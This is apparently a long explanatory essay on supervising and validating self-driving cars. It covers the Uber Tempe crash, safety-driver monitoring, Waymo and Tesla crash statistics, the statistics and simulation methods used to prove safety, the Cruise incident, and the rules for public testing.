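Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. She had supervised the car on this route 73 times, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

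The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and investigators estimated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. An operator who wasn't already watching the road might not have reacted that fast. In Vasquez's only other takeover on the trip, about 19 minutes earlier, she took control three seconds after the car sounded an alert that it was about to hand it back. She may not have hurried, since that was not an emergency, but the same delay after the curve would have left too little time to stop.

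### The safeguards that Uber had removed

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results may somewhat overstate how well the system would have worked.

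Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars in the autumn of 2017. Until then, one operator had watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave both tasks to one operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people. Uber's change gave the remaining operator an official reason to look away from the road and left nobody in the car to notice if she looked at something else.

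The camera facing the operator could have revealed the problem, but supervisors rarely watched its recordings. From April 2017 to February 2018, Uber's checks identified 18 operators who had broken its phone ban. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan.

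### Who took the blame

The NTSB, which investigates causes and doesn't assign legal blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

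Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber made an eventual crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone. Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

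In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish predicted something like this before the charges. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

Her argument starts from a mismatch between who controls an automated system and who is held responsible when it fails. Designers, managers and regulators shape what the system does, but they make their decisions months or years before an accident. Afterward, the person at the controls is the easiest to identify. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and managers had ignored a recurring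 fault in the filters. When an Air France jet crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish applies the idea to Tempe, where video showed the operator, Vasquez, looking down, which quickly moved press attention from the car to her. The case fits only partly, because Elish's definition concerns people who had limited control over what happened, and Vasquez could have stopped the car if she had been watching, as her job required. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in her situation. The NTSB's timeline suggests that an attentive person wouldn't have had to.

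However, one operator's neglect of her duty doesn't make the arrangement around her sound. Uber had found 18 others using phones, so it could expect some operator to be looking away when the software failed. Convicting one operator may deter others from watching television but doesn't stop their minds from wandering while their eyes are on the road, whereas automatic braking protects against both kinds of lapse.

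### Ways to keep a supervisor alert

Companies that rely on safety drivers can reply that the Tempe crash was a case of bad supervision, and that good supervision is possible. Uber made many changes before it resumed testing in December 2018. The changes address different weaknesses, and the details of the crash give some idea of how much each would have helped.

**Training** alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Vasquez had completed a three-week programme that included closed-course exercises with motorized dummies as jaywalking pedestrians. Uber's new programme adds material on distraction and fatigue, and requires operators to renew their certification every year. This should help operators recognize hazards and take over skilfully, but only if they are watching the road. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's criticism to remedies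 such as training and written procedures, which can worsen the problem they were meant to solve. For example, a company that trusts its training may feel safe enough to remove the second operator.

**Driver monitoring** targets the operator's inattention directly. Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. Seven of Vasquez's glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds. A chime set to sound after three seconds would have gone off repeatedly before Herzberg stepped into the road, and a supervisor might have ended the trip. For the last glance alone, the chime would have come three seconds before the impact, leaving her only about one second to start braking. So monitoring works mainly by breaking the habit of looking away early on. The cameras also measure only where operators look, not what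 they notice. Bainbridge mentions a similar failure in industrial plants, where managers had operators write down readings to keep them attentive, and the operators copied the numbers without taking them in.

In a two-person crew, the second operator can catch errors the driver misses and object if the driver uses a phone. If each person independently missed 1 error in 10, both would miss only 1 in 100. In practice the benefit is likely to be smaller, because both may relax after an uneventful hour and each may rely on the other. The second operator also usually has no pedals, so they have to warn the driver, who must then hear the warning and act on it.

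Shift limits reduce fatigue. Before the crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving, with a break after at most 4.5. Afterwards it allowed 4 hours in the driver's seat, with a break after 2. Two hours is still four times Bainbridge's half-hour. But Vasquez had been on the road for 39 minutes, and investigators found no sign of fatigue, so even a strict limit might not have helped.

Uber also kept Volvo's automatic braking on, removed the one-second pause and reduced the car's top speed to 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop. These changes may well have improved safety more than the others, because they make the supervisor's task easier or reduce the harm when the supervisor fails. At 25 miles an hour, a car with the Volvo's brakes stops in about 7 metres, a third of the distance it needs at 43.

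### The record of supervised driving

Uber's record before the Tempe crash looked reassuring. From September 2016 until then, its cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the Uber in 33 of them, and a passer-by vandalized a stopped car in two. In one of the remaining two, the Uber struck a bent post. In the other, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car.

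A record like this supports the view that supervision usually works, but it doesn't measure how much attention the operators were paying. An operator can watch television for weeks without a crash if the policy makes no dangerous errors. The 25 rear-end collisions are also hard to interpret. Elish points out, about a similar pattern in Google's cars, that an automated car may brake or hesitate in ways the driver behind doesn't expect. The safety driver would have little chance of preventing such a collision, and it would be recorded as somebody else's fault.

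Car owners who supervise Tesla's driver-assistance software have no employer watching them. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a commentator critical of the company, counts 950 crashes with deployed airbags in federal reports for January to September 2026, including 414 off the highway. Both the highway and non-highway totals had more than doubled in a year. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than the distance driven, though more of the driving also took place in cities, which are harder. A human was responsible for watching the road in every one of these crashes, but many may have been other drivers' fault, and nobody knows how many crashes the owners prevented.

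### Tesla's service in Austin

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin began in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with an observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). In January 2026 Tesla removed the observers from some cars, and press reports at the time described other Tesla cars following those cars. A person in a following car can see a mistake but can't reach the robotaxi's brake pedal.

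In September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, so nobody inside can steer it to avoid a crash. A day later, NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). By mid-November, Electrek had reported eight crashes (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*).

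That total combines two very different kinds of driving. Four crashes happened in the Austin robotaxi service at 5 miles an hour or less, and nobody was hurt. In two of these, another vehicle hit the Cybercab. In the third, the Cybercab drove into a flooded pothole with a safety monitor on board, and in the fourth, it drove over a kerb with a passenger inside. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* says the other four involved test cars with human drivers, including one at 53 miles an hour on a highway in Philadelphia. Two of these caused minor injuries.

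The test cars drove on highways and in several states, while the robotaxis mostly kept to slow streets in limited areas, so comparing them doesn't show that the cars are safer without a driver. Tesla withheld its descriptions of the four test crashes as confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the test drivers had time to react.

The wider Tesla robotaxi record has the same limits. By November, federal files held 43 crash reports, up from 22 in July. The median speed before the crash was 1 mile an hour and the highest was 29, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. In October Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles since January, AutoGuide notes. That mileage excludes trips with monitors, while the 43 reports include crashes with monitors on board, so the two figures can't be combined into a meaningful crash rate.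 To show what the monitors contributed, Tesla could publish the miles, crashes and takeovers separately for cars with and without them, on the same streets. As of November it had evidence from both kinds of cars, since it had used monitors in some as recently as August.

### What remote staff can do

When nobody in the car can drive it, the company still has people watching screens elsewhere who provide remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, a person answers a question or suggests a route while the car's software continues to drive. In remote driving, a person controls the steering and speed.

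Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff only advise its cars, and that the software can accept or reject the advice. The one exception it described is that a trained employee could move a blocked car forward at up to 2 miles an hour, which it said it had never done outside training. Tesla's remote staff do drive its cars. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes five collisions that followed a remote takeover. In July 2025 an operator in Austin drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour, after the safety monitor on board couldn't get it moving. In January 2026 another operator hit a construction barrier at 9 miles an hour. In August, operators hit a parked SUV and a dumpster in separate collisions at about 1 mile an hour or less. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff take control, so outsiders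 can't tell whether five collisions is a high number for the amount of remote driving.

Driving a car remotely is harder than driving from inside it for at least two reasons. The operator sees only what the cameras show, which may not include the last few centimetres beside a bumper, and can't feel the car move. The pictures and commands also take time to travel. If the delay is a quarter of a second each way and the operator reacts in one second, a car going 45 miles an hour travels 30 metres before it begins to brake. At 1 mile an hour it travels about 70 centimetres, which is little on an open street but too much between a utility pole and a dumpster. Either problem could explain the reported collisions, but the published accounts don't establish the cause.

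Remote staff can therefore help a car that has stopped and can't continue on its own. Even then they can make mistakes, as when the Waymo assistant failed to recognize a school bus's signals. They are much less useful against a sudden error at speed, both because of the delay and because, unless someone watches every car continuously, they depend on the car to alert them. A policy that has misinterpreted the road may not detect a problem to report. In Tempe, the software didn't detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. With the delays assumed here, a remote operator alerted at that moment would have started to brake 0.3 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

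## How much evidence is enough to remove the supervisor?

A safety driver who misses one dangerous error in ten still catches the other nine, so before a company removes the driver, it needs evidence of how often the policy would crash unsupervised. The simplest evidence is a long distance driven without a serious accident, and the company can calculate the required distance with basic statistics.

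### The 3/r rule

Suppose a policy causes deaths at a rate of *r* per mile and every mile carries the same small risk. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

A tester can choose *n* so that a policy with a death rate of *r* would have only a 5% chance of getting through without one:

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

If the policy then drives *n* miles and nobody dies, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below *r*.

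In the RAND research institute's report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that it matches that rate, a policy would have to drive about 275 million miles (443 million kilometres) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

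The required distance has changed little since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) projects 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which gives 272 million miles. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a national rate of 1.02 for that half-year, which raises the distance to 294 million miles. The full-year figure is fairer because the death rate is usually lower in the first months of the year. But the required distance will continue to grow if human drivers keep getting safer.

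A policy twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of passing this test by covering 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the policy needs about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. By their method, a policy 20% safer than people would need about 5 billion miles for even a 50% chance of proving it.

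Injuries are much more common, so testing for them takes far less driving. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule gives 3.9 million miles, which the 100 cars could cover in 65 days. The rule gives 1.6 million miles for reported crashes of any kind, which occur at a rate of 190 per 100 million miles.

A low injury rate doesn't prove a low death rate. Human drivers injure about 70 people for each one they kill, but a policy may have a different ratio. Suppose a policy halves the number of injuries by avoiding low-speed collisions, but the remaining injuries are three times as likely to be fatal because it sometimes fails to detect pedestrians when driving fast. Deaths would rise by 50% even though injuries fell by half.

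### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Waymo's driverless cars have driven far enough for researchers to compare their injury crashes with those of human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, but the mileage figures come from the company. As of July 2026, the study was a preprint that no journal had accepted.

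The two kinds of crash record are hard to compare because companies had to report almost any contact to the federal government, while people often don't report even injury crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident, counting "maybe" as yes.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate (95% interval) |
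|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With injuries | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hit the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's overall rate was therefore 68% lower, and the interval leaves no real doubt that it was lower by this measure. For cyclists, the interval is so wide that Waymo's cars could be much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers. The absence of deaths in the Waymo crashes is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on these roads, and at that rate a fleet would have a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without one.

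The result depends on the researchers' judgement about which incidents count. They excluded 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents as too minor. Waymo's rate would match the human one if about 139 of those 308 (45%) were actually reportable. A mistake of that size seems unlikely, because the police were involved in only 16% of the excluded incidents across all companies.

The companies also wrote the descriptions themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify the same kind of federal reports and compared its answers with the separate data fields. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model classified only 7 of them that way from the company's description. So the table's figure for hitting the car in front, which rests on two crashes and on descriptions like these, looks fragile.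 Jang checked this point with the damage data, though, and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were struck, while human drivers did both equally often.

About half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened with no one in the car, which makes its injury figures look better because fewer people were there to get hurt. In Jang's data, which covers several companies, 66% of serious crashes by human drivers injured someone, compared with 28% of serious driverless crashes and 44% of those with people in the driverless car. Jang concludes that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference, although trips with passengers may also differ in route and speed. By a rough estimate, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 60% lower than the human rate if crashes involving its empty cars had caused injuries as often as those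 involving its occupied ones, and every crash of unknown severity had also injured someone.

The human benchmark covers whole urban areas, while Waymo drove in selected parts of them. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, but nobody has published how many miles each group drove on such roads. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Because the San Francisco figure is based on just 25 crashes, the true reduction there could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%.

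Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on how anybody describes a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison, published by Waymo, covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment. The result points in the same direction as the institute's study, and because the two methods have different weaknesses, it is hard to attribute the whole difference to an error in the data.

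None of this applies to other companies, because only Waymo publishes detailed mileage. The average human driver is also a low standard in one respect, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

### Which miles count

Waymo's driverless fleet had covered 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. At that pace it would have reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million by the summer. They called driving that far before release an impossible proposition, and Waymo's miles did come after release. Waymo could drive so far only because it had already removed the supervisors, so these miles can't have been the evidence for removing them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many driverless cars were on the road.

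The 3/*r* rule also requires the same system, used in the same way, from the first mile to the last, as software reliability specialist Lorenzo Strigini points out (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). But driving software changes all the time. If a fleet covers 2 million miles a week and gets a new release every six weeks, each release has only 12 million miles of its own. If no one dies in those miles, we can conclude only that the release kills fewer than 25 people per 100 million miles, a limit about 23 times the human rate. Ignoring all earlier miles would be too strict, since most of the software carries over from one release to the next. But a single update caused Waymo's cars to start driving around stopped school buses after the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles.

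A new city raises the same problem. In Austin, Waymo had two reportable crashes in its first 555,000 driverless miles. That is 3.6 per million, slightly above the human rate there, but two crashes are compatible with anything from 0.4 to 13 per million. Insurers face this whenever they price a new customer, and they use a *credibility-weighted* average:

$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{local rate} + (1-Z)\times \text{rate elsewhere}, \qquad Z=\frac{n}{n+k}$$

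Here *n* is the local mileage, and *k* is the local mileage at which both records get equal weight. Waymo's rate outside Austin was about 1.25 per million miles. If *k* is 5 million miles, *Z* is 0.1 and the estimate for Austin is 1.5; if *k* is half a million, the estimate is 2.5. The right *k* depends on how much the risk differs between cities, which a company with four cities can hardly know. A move from city streets to freeways is harder to assess, because there may be no earlier record worth including in the average.

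Miles with a safety driver need a different correction. Suppose a car has driven 2 million supervised miles without injuring anyone, and the safety driver took over 20 times to avoid a collision. Engineers rerun those 20 cases in a simulator without the driver's intervention and find that three would have ended in an injury. The policy's estimated rate is then 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, the same as the rate for human drivers in the table. As with any rerun of a takeover, the accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

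### Making rare events common in simulation

If a simulator copies ordinary traffic faithfully, nearly all of its computing goes on uneventful driving. The usual remedy, running rare events more often and weighting the results back down, is called *importance sampling*:

$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

*N* is the number of simulated trips, and *C* is 1 if trip *x* ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. *p* is the trip's natural probability, and *q* is its probability in the simulator.

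Suppose that on one trip in a million, the driver ahead stops dead on a clear road. The simulator makes this happen on one trip in a hundred, so each such trip gets a weight of

$$\frac{1/1{,}000{,}000}{1/100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

In 100,000 simulated trips, the event happens about 1,000 times. If the policy crashes in 50 of those, the estimated crash rate is 50 × 1/10,000 ÷ 100,000, or one crash in 20 million trips. Without the reweighting, the simulator would need to run 20 million trips to expect one crash.

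Suppose drivers actually stop like this on three trips in a million. Every weight is then a third of what it should be, and so is the estimated crash rate. Running more simulations would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't correct the estimate.

Developers have to estimate *p* from real driving, so they again face a shortage of miles. To measure a one-in-a-million event to within 20%, they need to record it about 96 times, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for deaths, which takes about 96 million trips. They can often avoid this by calculating the probability of a rare event from those of more common ones. If a car cuts in on one trip in 1,000 and the car ahead brakes hard on one in 1,000, both happen on one trip in a million, provided they are independent. But impatient drivers may do both. If drivers who cut in are ten times as likely to brake hard, the true figure is one in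 100,000, and the estimated crash rate is ten times too low.

Choosing *q* is also difficult in heavy traffic, where any of 30 drivers might do something dangerous at any moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding traffic to choose when to make a dangerous move. Such training is normally slow because the algorithm learns nothing from harmless moments, which make up almost all of a drive. They removed those moments and joined up the critical ones, hence "dense". They then drove a real automated car on test tracks among virtual vehicles and reported that their method sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. That would reduce 275 million miles of ordinary testing to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

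The speed-up makes the shortage of miles manageable, but the result still depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces emergencies. Realism scores from ordinary lane changes don't measure that accuracy.

### A careful driver as the standard for one conflict

A crash rate is little help in judging how well the car drove in a particular crash. To judge that, a company can compare the car's actions with what a careful person would have done in its place. Waymo (2026) uses a computer model of such a person, which it calls the Reference Driver and developed with Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*, presents the research.

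The model assumes that people try to avoid surprises when they drive. It predicts what other road users will probably do and updates its predictions as the scene develops. When a car that should be waiting starts to pull out, evidence against the prediction accumulates until the model drops that prediction and brakes, swerves or does both. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the model also reproduces two known features of human perception. People judge an approaching object partly by how fast its image grows, and they gather evidence for a moment before they act. Waymo's previous model mainly predicted when an attentive, sober driver would react, not what that driver would do next.

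An invented case shows how engineers can use such a model. A car is travelling at 36 kilometres an hour (10 metres a second) when a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. Suppose the reference driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car hits her at about 31 kilometres an hour. If the policy brakes just as hard after 0.6 seconds, the car hits her at about 14 kilometres an hour. This would be a failure in a crash count, but the policy did better than a careful person would have. If she had stepped out 25 metres ahead, the reference driver would have stopped after 17 metres, so any collision would count against the policy.

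But the verdict depends on when the comparison starts. On a street lined with parked vans, a careful person might already have slowed to 18 kilometres an hour. With the same reaction time and braking, she would have stopped within 7 metres and hit nobody. A test that begins when the pedestrian appears gives both drivers the policy's speed, so it does not penalise the policy for going too fast. Waymo says that the new model can also anticipate risks and avoid conflicts altogether, which is the ability needed here. This matters in practice, since the NTSB has opened an investigation into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

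Waymo also helped write the standard it uses to judge its own cars. It has released the research code for non-commercial use, so academics can test whether the model is as careful as the company claims. The earlier version of the paper describes tests in three very different scenarios, a reasonable start but far fewer than the thousands Waymo hopes to apply the model to. And a model of collision avoidance can't be used to judge a car that breaks a rule without endangering anyone at that moment, as in many of the illegal passes of school buses in Austin.

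### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case has to combine these kinds of evidence, since none is enough alone. It usually starts with one claim, for example that the car will kill fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets. The developer divides this into smaller claims about particular dangers and failures, and supports each with evidence.

Take the danger of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, with invented numbers:

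$$\text{serious collisions per mile} = \text{encounters per mile} \times \text{share that end in a serious collision}$$

The first factor comes from road driving and the second from simulation. If safety drivers recorded 100 such encounters in a million miles, the rate is one per 10,000 miles, give or take about 20%. If the policy has 10 serious collisions in a million simulated variations, the share of variations that end in a serious collision is one in 100,000. Multiplying the rate by the share gives one serious collision per billion miles.

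Engineers use the closed track to check the simulator. Suppose they push a dummy into the car's path 300 times and the car always stops. By the 3/*r* rule, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 attempts. Multiplying that failure rate by the encounter rate supports a claim of at most one serious collision per million miles. The other factor of 1,000 depends entirely on the simulator, so engineers also need to compare each track run with its simulated copy.

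The weakest part of a safety case is often the list of dangers. Separate calculations for each listed danger do not cover one that nobody listed, such as Waymo's fault with school buses. Road miles give some protection. If the supervised cars drive a million miles and meet no unlisted danger, such dangers probably arise less than once in 333,000 miles. A rate near that limit would still be far too high to ignore if many of them could kill someone.

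Zoox, which runs robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals in Las Vegas, published a framework for its safety testing in August 2026, soon after federal regulators allowed it to charge for rides. According to InsideEVs' *Here's How Zoox's Robotaxi Safety Testing Will Work*, the framework covers hardware, software and operations, and the company wants to trace each failure to its root cause in one of them. Including operations makes sense because remote staff make mistakes too. InsideEVs praises the openness but notes that Zoox might not share the results. Without them, outsiders can assess Zoox's planned method but can't tell whether its cars are safe. The federal reports that Teoh and colleagues studied include 53 Zoox incidents up to 2024, ten of them possibly serious enough to report to the police, but without matching mileage these counts can't be converted into a rate for comparison.

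A safety case is easier to trust if the company states in advance what would prove it wrong. On the streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers would have about three injury crashes in 2 million miles. A driverless fleet with the same crash rate would have seven or more in that distance only about 3% of the time, so a company could commit beforehand to putting the safety drivers back if its new fleet had seven. But this rule takes effect only after seven crashes have hurt people. The company can act sooner if it also investigates each crash and near miss, and withdraws the cars when any one of them contradicts a claim in the safety case.

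## Who may expose the public to an unproven driving policy, and on what terms?

A safety case can be wrong, and the people who could be hurt include pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who had no say in the test. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who sign a consent form and can leave, they may not even know that a computer is driving the test car. Critics of public testing conclude that the developer must show that the policy is safe before it drives among people who never agreed to take part.

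No city could get individual consent from everyone on its streets, and none does so for human drivers. A newly licensed 17-year-old also puts others at risk, but people accept that risk collectively, through a licensing law that an elected government can change. Consent to automated cars likewise has to come mainly through rules about what a developer must show, who checks it and who can stop the cars afterwards. Those who want lenient rules argue that delay also harms people, because human drivers keep crashing in the meantime.

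### The argument from delay

In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves quantified this argument. They compared three possible US policies, which would allow automated cars onto the market once the cars were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. A stricter threshold means a later start. Nobody knew how fast the cars would spread or improve, so they ran their model under hundreds of combinations of assumptions.

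In the short term, the 10% threshold saved more lives in nearly all cases. In the long term, waiting never reduced total deaths, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

Simple arithmetic shows where such large numbers can come from. Suppose human drivers kill 36,000 people a year, and automated cars that are 10% safer take over a tenth of the driving. They save 360 lives a year, so a five-year delay means 1,800 more deaths. If the cars later do all the driving and are 90% safer, they save 32,400 lives a year, and reaching that point five years sooner saves 162,000. Nearly all the benefit of an early release therefore depends on whether it makes those much safer cars arrive sooner. If developers could improve the policy just as quickly with safety drivers on board, releasing it early without them would save far fewer lives.

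A regulator also can't tell when a policy is 10% safer, because proving an improvement that small would take billions of miles of driving, as Kalra's earlier work with Susan Paddock showed. RAND's comparison assumes that the cars really are safer, but a car that its developer believes is 10% safer might be 30% more dangerous.

A death total also doesn't show who is harmed. If automated cars saved 100 of their passengers and killed 50 more cyclists, deaths would fall by 50, but cyclists would have good reason to object.

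The National quotes David Wong, of a British motor industry body, as saying that human faults such as speeding and distraction accounted for two thirds of Britain's collisions in 2023, so in theory all of those were avoidable. This is true only if the software makes no new mistakes. Suzy Charman, who directs the Road Safety Foundation, told the newspaper that there will never be a complete guarantee, but the cars have "got to do better than us".

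Early release can also cause the delay it was meant to prevent, if a bad crash turns regulators and the public against the technology. Something close to this happened to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal near Fifth and Market Streets, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car braked, but hit her at about 19 miles (30 kilometres) an hour and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching nearly 8 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

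Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was supposed to pull over and clear the lane. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't keep track of them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

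Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, and the manoeuvre would pass any simulated test in which another car had hit the vehicle. Simulation would have exposed the fault only if someone had thought to place a person under the vehicle and the simulator had reproduced what the sensors register in that position. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars.

Cruise then made its situation worse in its meetings with regulators on 3 October. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise also hired, reported that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. Staff planned to play the full video rather than describe what happened, but connection problems interrupted it, and they didn't mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. The DMV suspended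 Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive anyone. But Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA had also left out the dragging. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA in 2024, and later a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

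### A test for each set of rules

Suppose a new company has trained a policy entirely in simulation, where it passes every test. The company wants to put it on a public road next week, in an ordinary car with nobody supervising. The table shows what would happen under the main sets of rules in December 2026.

| Rules | Evidence needed first | Who checks | After a software update | Would they stop the company? |
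|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 50,000 miles with a test driver, safety case | DMV | No new approval within the same operating limits | Yes |
| US federal | None about driving skill | Nobody in advance | No approval; recall if defective | No |
| European Union | Safety audit, track and road tests | National approval authority | New approval if approved features change | Yes |
| UN regulation | Safety audit, safety case; simulated, track and road tests | National approval authority | As in the EU | Yes, once in force |
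| Britain (pilots) | No fixed list in the Act | Ministers, plus local consent for taxi-like services | Depends on the permit | Probably |
| China | Closed-course and road tests | Ministries and city governments | Ministry approval for changes to automated driving | Yes |

### California

California has the most detailed of these rules, and it rewrote them in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. A company testing cars must complete 50,000 miles in each testing stage before moving to the next stage. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles in each stage before deployment, although California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lets a company start testing them without a driver after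 250,000 miles with one.

The hypothetical company could apply only for the first stage, for which Article 3.7 requires a safety case and tests of the vehicle itself in controlled conditions as close as practicable to the intended roads. The DMV can ask outside experts to review the safety case. Robotaxi companies must also meet the state utilities commission's separate requirements, which the new rules did not change (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

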